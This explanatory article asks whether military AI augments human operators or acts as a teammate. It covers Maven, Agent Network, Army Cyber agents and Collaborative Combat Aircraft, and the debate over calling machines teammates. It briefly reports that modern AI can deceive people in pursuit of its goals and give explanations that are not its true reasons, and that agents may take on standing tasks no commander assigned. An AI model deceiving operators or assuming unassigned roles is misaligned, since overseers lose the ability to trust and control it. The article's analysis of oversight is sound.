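# Should defence AI support human operators or act as a teammate? The distinction and what it means for oversight

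## How does AI that augments an operator differ from an AI teammate?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Augmentation uses AI to improve what a person perceives, works out or does, while that person keeps the task and the decision. An AI teammate has a standing role in a team. It carries out its own share of interdependent work, in which each member depends on what the others do, and makes some choices without waiting for a request each time. Both uses appear in staff planning, intelligence, cyber defence and uncrewed vehicles as well as in weapons. Official documents often call both human-machine teaming, and a human-machine team can be any arrangement of people and machines working on one task.

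AI that augments an operator helps with a job that remains the operator's. For example, an intelligence analyst may have several hundred hours of drone video to get through. Software scans the footage, marks objects that look like launchers or vehicles, and lists the most likely targets first. The analyst opens the entries, rejects some, checks others against a second source and passes a few on. The software may save days, but the analyst can do the same job without it, more slowly.

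A fighter pilot might tell an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside to protect the crewed one. The uncrewed aircraft might fly ahead and search with its own radar, or place itself between the pilot and an approaching threat, and it can switch between the two without further instruction. The pilot flies differently as a result, perhaps relying on the uncrewed aircraft to watch part of the sky, which then goes unwatched if that aircraft fails.

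Test flights have come partway towards the pilot's case. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an F-22 pilot who acted as an airborne "quarterback" and gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A. The YFQ-44A is one of the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft and wants to fly with its crewed fighters.

### Autonomy, agents and the loop

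The analyst's software is a decision-support system, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its next action. An agent can either augment an operator or act as a teammate. For example, an agent might search archives for an hour to answer an analyst's question, then write a memo. It chooses its own steps, but it still augments the analyst, who set the question and will decide what to do with the answer.

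Autonomy is a system's freedom to act without human input. The term means little without answers to two questions from *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a 2022 US National Academies report: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A person who may act only on command has low autonomy for that action. A spacecraft that detects a fault and puts itself into "safe mode" has high autonomy for protecting itself, even if it has little freedom in everything else.

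Military writers usually describe a person's role by their place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person who is watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is running. Each phrase applies to a single function, so one aircraft can fit all three at once, with people out of the loop for keeping its wings level, on the loop for its route and in the loop for firing.

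Published accounts do not always make clear whether a person must approve an action or can veto it. In July 2026 the US Air Force reported that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, and stressed that it had retained human oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean either role. Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee meaningful human control, which requires that people can make timely, informed choices that affect what a system does.

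### Definitions of a team

The National Academies committee drew on research on human teams to define a team as two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. An AI system can be a teammate only if it is capable of interdependence and has some autonomy in how it carries out its work. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map and perform better with them, but they are not teammates because they have no capabilities that interlock with the soldier's and no shared understanding of the job.

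The committee also held that people who report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders are not a team. By the same reasoning, ten AI feeds that each report to one commander are not a team, however capable each one is. The committee rejected the idea that a person and an AI system on the same team must have equal authority or responsibility, and it noted general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge. It also judged that the AI of its day fell well short of being an effective teammate. That judgment predates today's AI agents, but the committee's criteria for a team do not depend on it.

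*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming as a military process with a feedback loop that changes what both the human and the machine do. The guide comes from two think tanks, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States. Its example is a drone in contested airspace. The operator's rules of engagement limit what the drone may do, and the drone's classification of targets changes what the operator decides next. Artillery has no such loop, because the gunner knows what the gun can do and can predict the result, and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own that the gunner must account for.

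The feedback loop captures the fact that people around a teammate have to change what they do, which a list of team features can miss. On its own, though, it is too broad, because a ranked list of targets also changes what an analyst does next, and the analyst's corrections may change the next list. Kaushal and colleagues deal with such cases by distinguishing "collaboration" on cognitive tasks, above all decision-making, from "teaming" on complex tasks in physical space. That sorts systems by the kind of work rather than by who is assigned it, so planning software with duties of its own would count as a collaborator because it has no body. By contrast, *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency's technology branch, allows the machine member of a team to be pure software.

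In other respects Rickli and colleagues require much more of a teammate. They place systems on a scale from tool to collaborator to teammate, and reserve "teammate" for machines that share mental models and awareness of the situation with people, communicate in both directions and trade tasks fluidly. They put Project Maven, the US programme that detects and flags objects in surveillance footage, between tool and collaborator. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, is closer to a teammate but does not yet qualify. By their account, no real human-machine team was in operation in early 2024.

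Their standard describes how a good team works. Oversight needs a lower threshold, because a machine with no model of its colleagues' minds can still be given a task that their lives depend on. Whether such a machine should be called a "teammate" is a separate question.

### A test in five questions

These definitions can be boiled down to five questions about any given system.

1. Who starts the action? A system that augments a person works when that person turns to it. A system in a teammate role begins when its role calls for it. The National Academies committee pointed to studies of military tactical teams in training, in which the most successful teams could identify and begin additional tasks when needed.

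2. Who holds the task? A quick check is to imagine the system switched off. If a person carries on with the same job at a slower pace, the person held the task. If a piece of work stops, the system may have held it. The check misfires for some plain tools (a soldier without a rifle cannot shoot), so it needs the other questions beside it.

3. May the system choose the means? "Fly to this point" leaves almost nothing open. "Keep that aircraft safe" leaves nearly everything open.

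4. Must others adapt to it? This is interdependence, and it comes in degrees. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four from psychology: pooled, where members contribute without interacting; sequential, where one must act before another can; reciprocal, where two go back and forth; and intensive, where everyone works as a unit. Advice followed by a decision is sequential. With reciprocal and intensive work, people have to plan around what the system is going to do.

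5. Can it ask, refuse or warn? NASA researchers, whom the National Academies committee cites, made two-way communication about the goals of a mission and the reasons behind it a basic tenet of teaming. Refusal can be as modest as declining an instruction that would take an aircraft outside its permitted area.

A system is in a teammate role if it has its own task, starts some of the work itself, has some choice in how to do it, and works with people who must adapt to it. The ability to ask, refuse or warn shows how well it can fill that role. A system without this ability can still be in the role, but the people working with it will learn of problems late. A device can also give warnings without being a teammate, as a fuel gauge does.

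The table applies the questions to four systems: the target-ranking software, the uncrewed aircraft, a planning aid and a radar-hunting munition. The planning aid is like those the US Air Force tried out in DASH, a series of battle-management experiments. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that machines in DASH 2 produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. The munition, once launched, searches an area for an enemy radar and strikes it with no further human input.

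| System | Who starts the action? | Who holds the task? | May it choose the means? | Must others adapt to it? | Can it ask, refuse or warn? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-ranking software | The analyst | The analyst | No | Little; the analyst can ignore the list | At most, it can flag low confidence | Augmentation |
| DASH-type planning aid | The operator | The operator | It composes options; a person picks | Only after a person adopts an option | Only through the options it offers | Augmentation |
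| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | The pilot gives a directive; the aircraft starts the steps within it | The aircraft, for its part of the mission | Yes, within the directive; people oversee weapon release | Yes | Depends on its software and data link | A narrow teammate role, when the directive is broad |
| Radar-hunting munition | A person launches it; it then acts alone | The munition, after launch | Yes, within its search area | No, beyond keeping clear | No | Neither: an autonomous weapon outside any team |

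The entry for the aircraft is the least certain, because it depends on the orders the aircraft receives. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists the orders an F-22 pilot gave another uncrewed jet, the MQ-20: perform tactical manoeuvres, adjust waypoints, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated engagements. Adjusting a waypoint is close to flying the aircraft by remote control. A combat air patrol, in which an aircraft holds an area and watches for intruders, can leave many more decisions to the aircraft. One mission could therefore involve both augmentation and teaming.

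It is hard to tell how much the MQ-20 decided for itself. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* quotes the president of its manufacturer praising the software's ability to use onboard sensors to make "independent decisions" and execute the pilot's commands, but the quote comes from the company selling the aircraft and doesn't specify which decisions. There is firmer evidence that uncrewed aircraft can depend on one another. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reports that software called Hivemind enabled several of the aircraft to fly in formation and execute tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Aircraft in formation must constantly adjust to one another, but a person has to adjust to them only when a crewed aircraft joins them or depends on what they do.

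### A lone munition and a planner that never fires

The munition acts with the least human input of the four, but it is not a teammate. The usual scales of autonomy cannot show this, because they rank systems by how much they do without a person and do not record whether anyone else's work depends on theirs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), for instance, sets out five levels: human operated; operator assistance; task autonomy, in which a system independently carries out pre-set tasks that an operator has started; conditional autonomy, in which an operator selects an action and supervises it in specified conditions; and highly autonomous, in which a system makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined.

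A munition that selects its own target in a search area belongs near the top of that scale. After launch, it takes no new instructions and sends nothing back, so nobody learns of its next choice in time to adjust a plan around it. More generally, Kaushal and colleagues distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system. Full autonomy lacks the interdependence that they treat as the defining feature of a team.

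Conversely, an AI agent with no body or weapon can be more of a teammate than the aircraft in the table. For example, an air headquarters might give an agent the standing job of running the aerial refuelling schedule. The agent would monitor fuel states and delays, move tanker aircraft within limits set by the commander, notify the squadrons, and object when a new mission would leave a patrol short of fuel. It would start work unprompted, hold a task, choose how to carry it out and give warnings, and every squadron that needed fuel would have to adapt to it. It would therefore be more of a teammate than the aircraft on all five questions. A mistake in its schedule could still kill an aircrew, but a debate about oversight limited to weapons would not cover it.

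### One label for two uses

The label "human-machine teaming" does not show whether an AI system augments an operator or acts as a teammate. The DASH experiments have the
 phrase in their full name, but in them the machines made recommendations and people decided. A Royal Australian Air Force study page on DASH 2 credits human-machine teaming with faster decisions "without replacing operator judgment", which is nearly a definition of augmentation. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* likewise describes AI systems in the next experiment, DASH 3, as recommending courses of action, which they generated in under a minute by weighing risk, fuel and time.

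British usage is similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's strategy describes human-machine teaming as human cognition, inventiveness and responsibility combined with machine-speed analysis. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in a UK government concept note of May 2024 on "human-machine teamed" decision-making, describe a middle ground in which people supply context, goals and constraints while machines process data and generate recommendations. Rickli and colleagues trace the looseness to a 2018 British concept note, which did not directly define the term but referred to effectively integrating humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. They note that a drone operator who uses image-recognition software to find an artillery target would meet that description.

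A June 2026 article from the Air Force Reserve Command applies "human-machine teaming" to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which may take on part of a mission themselves. The term covers both on-screen recommendations and armed jets flying in formation.

Researchers also use the word "team" for a person advised by an AI system, which limits what their results can show. Hughes and Habli, at the University of York, examined 54 experimental studies of "human-AI teams". In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI system advised and one person made the final decision, often on a task the person could have done alone, such as labelling images. Hughes and Habli doubt that lessons from such pairs apply to teams that share leadership and work back and forth. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would not qualify if a team required an AI system that is more than a tool and has capabilities of its own.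 They also found that the standard features of teams in psychology do not by themselves separate tools from teammates. For example, one of those features is interdependence, and even an adviser and a decision-maker are sequentially interdependent. This is a good reason to also ask who is assigned the task and who may choose how to do it.

### How a system changes use without a decision

Suppose the refuelling planner began as decision support. For six months staff officers accept every small change it recommends, so one of them turns on a setting that lets changes of under ten minutes go through unreviewed. The squadrons stop ringing to confirm. The planner now has its own task and people adapt to it, although no commander has signed anything that gives it a role.

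Defence writers expect this kind of shift, and some welcome it. The UK government note says that trust in machines grows as they prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy". "Inevitably" is too strong, since the same paragraph warns that errors easily erode trust, and commanders can set limits that stay in place however well a machine performs. Kaushal and colleagues treat teaming as a possible stepping stone towards greater autonomy, because it lets armed forces develop and test both the systems and their own ability to use them responsibly. Armed forces would be choosing that change, but Rickli and colleagues describe one that people may not notice. Research suggests that people defer more readily to a machine's judgement the more demanding, hurried and stressful the situation is. An officer who approves recommendations under those conditions is still formally making the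 decision, but may in practice be deferring to the machine.

A software update can also move an aircraft from supporting its operator towards acting as a teammate. According to the Air Force Reserve Command article, the US Air Force treats the mission autonomy of its uncrewed aircraft as "software sold separately" from the airframe, so that it can update the software easily. An update could widen what an aircraft may do unasked while its squadron, pilots and official description stayed the same. The reverse can happen too. A pilot who loses confidence in an uncrewed aircraft and steers it from waypoint to waypoint has taken back the task, whatever the programme calls the aircraft.

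## Should a machine be called a teammate?

A machine can have its own task whether or not people call it a teammate. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, still disagree about the word because it may change how designers build a machine and how operators treat it.

The disagreement goes back to the 1960s. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, traces it to two computing pioneers. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would join in making decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend what people could do themselves. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had much the same argument with Pattie Maes of MIT in several public debates. Maes wanted software agents that took the initiative because they knew their users' interests, and Shneiderman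 wanted people to understand and control their devices. Shneiderman writes in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the argument started from the question of control.

### The case against the word

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, did much to make it appealing to call a machine a teammate. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes a laboratory experiment with 56 people. Participants who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to treat it as part of their team, and went along more with the information it gave them. Sharing a team identity with the computer, without this dependence, had no such effect.

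By 2007 Nass had turned against the idea of robots as teammates. He and Victoria Groom argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people would find them untrustworthy and reject them. Shneiderman quotes them in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." In their view, calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect that it can fill a human role, and people react badly when it cannot.

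Shneiderman also argues that designers need not make machines more like people just because people respond to them socially. He describes a rescue robot whose designers had it send text messages about what its camera was "seeing", when the operator could have learned more, and faster, by looking at the picture. The designers had copied the way a human colleague would report instead of using the robot's better ability to share images.

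He also argues that computers are never liable or accountable, and that the armed forces take the chain of command too seriously to blur who is responsible. Neil Armstrong was in charge when he landed on the Moon, despite the automation on board, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also objects to the word "partner". He says one has to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with AI only the answers matter.

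Shneiderman proposes alternatives to "teammate", such as "supertools" and "tele-bots". Supertools amplify what a person can do, as microscopes and web search do. His examples include the Bloomberg Terminal, a dense display of financial data. Tele-bots are devices that people control, often from a distance, such as surgical robots, drones and the Mars rovers. Shneiderman uses the rovers to show that a machine can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. They avoid obstacles by themselves while dozens of operators on Earth control their systems.

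In most of his examples, a person steers or plans each move. "Tele-bot" fits the uncrewed MQ-20 jet well when an F-22 pilot adjusts its waypoints. But the term is misleading when the pilot orders a combat air patrol and turns to something else, because it suggests that somebody is controlling actions that the aircraft is choosing.

### The National Academies' reply

The National Academies committee answered Shneiderman directly. It granted that his arguments had merit, then defended "teammate" in four steps.

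1. The committee defined a team by function: what each member must do, know and contribute, whatever it is made of.

2. A team member need not be human. Armed forces have long worked with birds and with mammals other than people. When a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers, trained search dogs and drones all had interdependent roles in the response. A dog or a drone need not search as a person would in order to belong to such a team. Other researchers lean on the same comparison, according to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human-factors specialists.

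3. The need to coordinate grows as a machine becomes more capable. A drone that hovers where the operator put it needs little coordination. If it can leave its post to follow an intruder, others must know when it will go and who will cover the gap. Research on human teams deals with such problems, and the committee wanted designers to draw on it.

4. Membership of a team does not make a person and a machine equal in authority, responsibility or ability.

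The second step answers Shneiderman's worry about humanlike designs, at least in principle, because a teammate doesn't have to resemble a person any more than a dog does. Under the fourth step, the two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because both want a person in charge.

The reply is weaker against Groom and Nass's point. A committee can define "teammate" carefully for its readers, but an operator who hears the word in a briefing will probably take it in its ordinary sense. The comparison with animals does not settle the matter either. Soldiers know roughly what a dog can do, and its handler is responsible for it. Operators have fewer clues to an AI system's limits, and an update can change those limits suddenly.

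### Which criteria AI now meets

Around 2021, the committee conceded that AI fell short of an effective teammate, but it saw value in the word, partly as a target for designers. Its criteria included interdependence, autonomy and two-way communication. The NASA researchers it cited also wanted operators to be able to see what the machine is doing and why, and to reassign tasks as conditions change. The committee added that people must be able to predict the system's behaviour and control it in time.

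Communication has changed the most. A language model can now discuss a plan, explain a recommendation and defend it in ordinary words. Uncrewed jets flying in formation also show some autonomy and interdependence. The F-22 pilot could reassign tasks in a simple way, by choosing between waypoints and a patrol.

Machines still fall short as teammates in transparency and predictability. A language model can nearly always produce a reason for what it did, but that reason may not be the true explanation. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, note that modern AI can deceive people in pursuit of its goals, and that users learn little from watching a machine-learning system work. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed research on decision support and found a "fluency trap", in which fluent systems often raise people's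 trust without improving their decisions. A machine that converses well may therefore seem a better teammate than it is.

The abilities also tend to be found in different machines. Language models talk well, but in defence they mostly advise. The jets do interdependent work, but published accounts of their tests mainly describe the pilot giving the aircraft orders. An aircraft that could accurately explain why it was leaving its station would come much closer to what the committee had in mind.

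Developers can now build the same model into a product that waits for requests or one that starts work unprompted, so the dispute is now partly about a design choice. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, discusses that choice. In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, Bruni and colleagues reject both options and propose the term "sidekick" for a machine that does work itself and helps others do theirs. They have applied the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. Shneiderman, however, lists "sidekick" among the appealing words that may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed".

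### Experiments on the label

Researchers have begun to test how calling an AI a teammate affects people. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), Alexandra Harris-Watson, Changyoon Byun and Lindsay Larson first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate also credited it with more of a mind. A survey cannot show which belief came first, so the researchers then varied the label themselves.

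In one study, 485 students imagined a newcomer joining their team. Some read about a person and others about an AI system, described as either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI's agency, meaning its ability to reason and pursue goals, at 4.68 on a seven-point scale when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support", a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label made no difference for the human newcomer.

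A further 505 students read about an AI system described as either a "tool" or a "teammate", and the label had opposing effects. "Teammate" made the AI seem to have more agency, which raised its perceived usefulness by 0.10 points, its ease of interaction by 0.09 and the students' intention to work with it by 0.13. When the analysis controlled for how much of a mind the students saw in the AI, the label lowered the same three ratings by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the label may also make people feel threatened or worry about their jobs. They propose "support" as a safer word for today's systems, although the negative effect did not appear consistently across their studies.

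Hoffmann, Wollstein, Zimber and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, found that presenting AI as a teammate rather than a tool had little effect on how people saw it. About 150 people read a text that described the AI software as one or the other, and imagined a working day in recruitment or science with its help. They then placed the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 28 in the tool group and 31 in the teammate group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

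Participants' own view of the AI mattered more. The more they saw it as a teammate, the more cohesion they felt with it (a correlation of 0.80) and the more they trusted it (0.60). The correlation with cohesion is so high that the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who agrees that "The AI and I together form a social unit" will probably also report a good relationship with it.

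Both research teams used imagined situations, but in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people worked online with a real language model on a task in which each depended on the other. People given the model as a teammate trusted it significantly more than those given it as a tool, and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Their earlier experience with AI still helped predict their opinion of the model. The label may have had an effect here because participants could converse with the model, whereas people reading a vignette see only the label.

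### From students to soldiers

These experiments show that a label can shift first impressions, and that the direction depends on the setting. Most of the participants were students or other civilians, and mistakes had no consequences for them, so the results cannot show whether an officer at the end of a night shift will question a target that the software has ranked first.

The measures suit employers better than armed forces. An employer may want to know whether staff intend to use a new system, but a soldier often has to use whatever the unit issues. Higher trust may look like a success in an office, but in a headquarters it helps only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. None of these results shows that calling a system a "teammate" brings people's trust closer to how reliable the system is. Soldiers may also train with a system for months, and the label may matter less by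 then. Harris-Watson and colleagues point out that people's reactions to AI often change with repeated use, and that a brief description may show the largest effect a label can have.

Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026), mostly based at the US Navy's submarine medical research laboratory, found that people who used technology as a "tool" believed they were more accurate than people who used it as a "teammate". One possible explanation is that people take credit for what a tool gets right. If so, calling a system a "tool" also carries a risk, because an overconfident operator may check less.

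Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which US Air Force fighter pilots flew a simulated mission with an automated teammate. The pilots collaborated better when its messages were benevolent. Trained aircrew evidently respond to a machine's manner, but this finding does not show whether calling it a teammate affects them.

### Expectations, trust and blame

Calling a machine a teammate matters most when the person and the machine disagree. Matthews and colleagues propose that someone who thinks of an AI system as a tool will treat a disagreement as a technical problem and go back to the data, while someone who thinks of it as a humanlike teammate may take the disagreement personally. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft leaves its patrol to investigate a contact. A pilot who thinks of it as a tool might ask which sensor reading caused the change. A pilot who thinks of it as a wingman might feel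 let down and be slower to look for a fault. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, and there is still little evidence about such conflicts.

They also separate trust in a machine's performance from trust in its goodwill. Calling a machine a teammate encourages both, although only performance can be tested on a test range. Goodwill may matter less with machines. Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?* describes a 2023 experiment by Harris-Watson's team in which participants believed they were working with AI but were actually working with a person. The participants cared more about competence than likability, the reverse of what people usually want from human colleagues.

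The evidence on blame comes from civilian work. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) were happy to treat a language model as a teammate for brainstorming, where nothing was final, but grew uneasy when it contributed to decisions. One said that once the system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some delayed using capable systems, or avoided them, because they could not establish who would be accountable.

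People may also blame themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tested this hypothesis by asking people to imagine assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, then to rate their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. Because the study compared an AI partner with a human one, it cannot isolate the effect of the word "teammate". But it raises the possibility that operators will take the blame for choices they could not control, which would be as unfair as letting them shift blame to the machine.

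Armed forces already choose names with responsibility in mind. According to Shneiderman, the US Air Force moved from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make clear that the pilots were responsible. It now calls its newest uncrewed jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft. That name again omits the pilot, although people still oversee the release of the aircraft's weapons.

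## Which military systems augment people, and which have roles of their own?

Most of the AI that armed forces use every day in late 2026 augments people. The best-documented systems are American and range from targeting software with more than 100,000 users to uncrewed jets that have fired missiles only in tests. AI agents fall between the two, and what they may do without a person is changing quickly.

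### Decision support: Maven and GenAI.mil

The Maven Smart System is software that helps US forces identify targets from intelligence. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into this work, and the data company Palantir built the present system. Maven puts satellite images, surveillance footage and other intelligence on one screen, marks objects that may be military and suggests targets. It sorts new material as it comes in, without waiting for a request, but a mark has no effect until somebody uses it. A person decides whether a marked object is what it appears to be, whether to attack it and with what.

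US forces used Maven in combat during the war in Iran, pairing it with Anthropic's language model Claude to sift classified data in real time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Citing the Washington Post, the article adds that the systems suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise locations and sped up the campaign. This is good evidence that the software did a lot of work, but weaker evidence about the people's role, because it leaves out how many suggestions they rejected and how long they spent on each.

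Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations in October. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's uses, so many of its users may have no part in targeting.

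The Pentagon's AI chief also says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This complicates the test of imagining a system switched off, because an analyst who lost Maven would still have the same job but might no longer have the older tools to do it with. Such dependence makes a failure more serious, but it does not give the software a role of its own, just as a headquarters' dependence on email does not give email one.

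GenAI.mil is a website that gives US defence staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini, and GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists it among the seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy. The model responds only when a user asks for something, such as a summary, a draft or some code, and the user decides what to do with the result. Much of the use is mundane. For example, Gemini on GenAI.mil is credited with the illustration for the U.S. Army's July 2026 article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

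The article itself is about COA-GPT, experimental software that Army researchers took to an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. "COA" stands for course of action, the military term for a possible way to carry out a mission. Soldiers and leaders use the software to work on plans together, so it too augments them.

### Agents for planning and targeting

An AI agent can do more than answer the question it is given. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, another of the seven projects. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. Palantir supplies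 part of the technology, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies software for coordinating the agents.

The person's role is to choose how to respond. Suppose a missile battery leaves its base. Without being asked to look at that battery, an AI agent might notice the movement in a satellite image, compare it with intercepted radio traffic, and offer the duty officer two ways to respond. The officer can take either option, ask for another or do nothing.

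The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but its agents must still select what to show officers, who cannot choose an option they never see. If staff stop watching the feeds because the agents watch them, Agent Network could have a role of its own in surveillance while also augmenting a commander's decisions.

Officials have described the project's limits differently. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the project, gives the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. "Execution" might only mean that agents pass on approved orders and find an available aircraft, or it might mean more. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agents' intended uses include "predictive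 targeting" and that people will supervise them. Supervision could mean approving each step or monitoring the agents for problems.

There is less evidence of this system's use than of Maven's. The launch announcement promised testing throughout "development and fielding", which suggests the system was still in development, and included no results from operations.

Some of the doubts about Agent Network concern its ability. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it will make things up when a task needs more computation than that. This argument applies less to agents, which can work through a task in many steps and pass calculations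 to other software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One of seeing them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

Pashkov worries more about a confident agent that runs with no log and no person who "owns the call". A defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network had a related concern, because many offices are starting to use agents and staff can build their own. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. In those conditions, an agent could end up with a standing task in a headquarters that no commander assigned.

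### Agents at US Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which uses AI to operate, secure, defend and attack computer networks, has taken a more formal approach. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports an October 2026 talk by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. The command gives every agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role as it would train a soldier. People watch the agents carry out routine tasks, and each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. A governance board then decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised.

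Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", which in the strict sense would mean that a person approves each action. But Eubank also said that an agent can finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, and nobody could approve every step at that speed. People may instead approve the finished result, or certain risky steps. A daily check-in would be enough for an agent writing a report on old network logs, but it would come far too late if an agent cut off part of the Army's own network by mistake.

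These agents are closer to a teammate role than anything in Maven, because they have assigned work and human teams meet them as part of their daily routine. They don't have permission to act alone, but the board can grant it one task at a time. Outsiders can also question the board about those decisions. There was no such body for the refuelling planner whose settings gradually moved towards autonomy.

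The evidence comes from Eubank, the officer in charge, speaking at an Army conference. He gave no error rates and did not separate defence from attack in describing the agents' work. The difference matters because a person can often reverse a wrongly blocked connection, while an attack may damage someone else's network.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the clearest case of a machine with its own share of a team's work. Stassis reports that in the October 2026 test with an F-22, software on board the YFQ-44A interpreted the pilot's directives and executed them in real time. The aircraft flew manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot decided what the aircraft should achieve, and the software worked out how to fly it. In a test a year earlier with the older MQ-20, an F-22 pilot gave commands from a tablet in the cockpit,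 according to SlashGear.

People kept more of the decisions in the weapons tests. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives an account of the July 2026 test from Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A. After the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Anduril's software received a track, meaning data on where the target was and how it was moving. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired a real AIM-120 missile "as instructed". The target was digital, so there was nothing in the sky to hit.

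The second type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired its first AIM-120 in a test that the Air Force announced on 30 November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this target was digital too. The missile came from an internal bay, which helps keep the aircraft hard to see on radar. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) notes that no comparable drone had done this before.

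According to *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July test, the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". But General Dale White, who oversees the programme, adds that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

Both statements can be true. A pilot might approve a shot at one track within the next minute, and the aircraft might then turn, close the distance and fire when the missile has the best chance of hitting. The July test was similar, with one operator and one target. The parameters could also be much wider, such as any hostile bomber that enters a certain area. A person would still have authorised firing, but the aircraft would choose which bomber to shoot and when. The announcement does not specify how wide the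 parameters may be.

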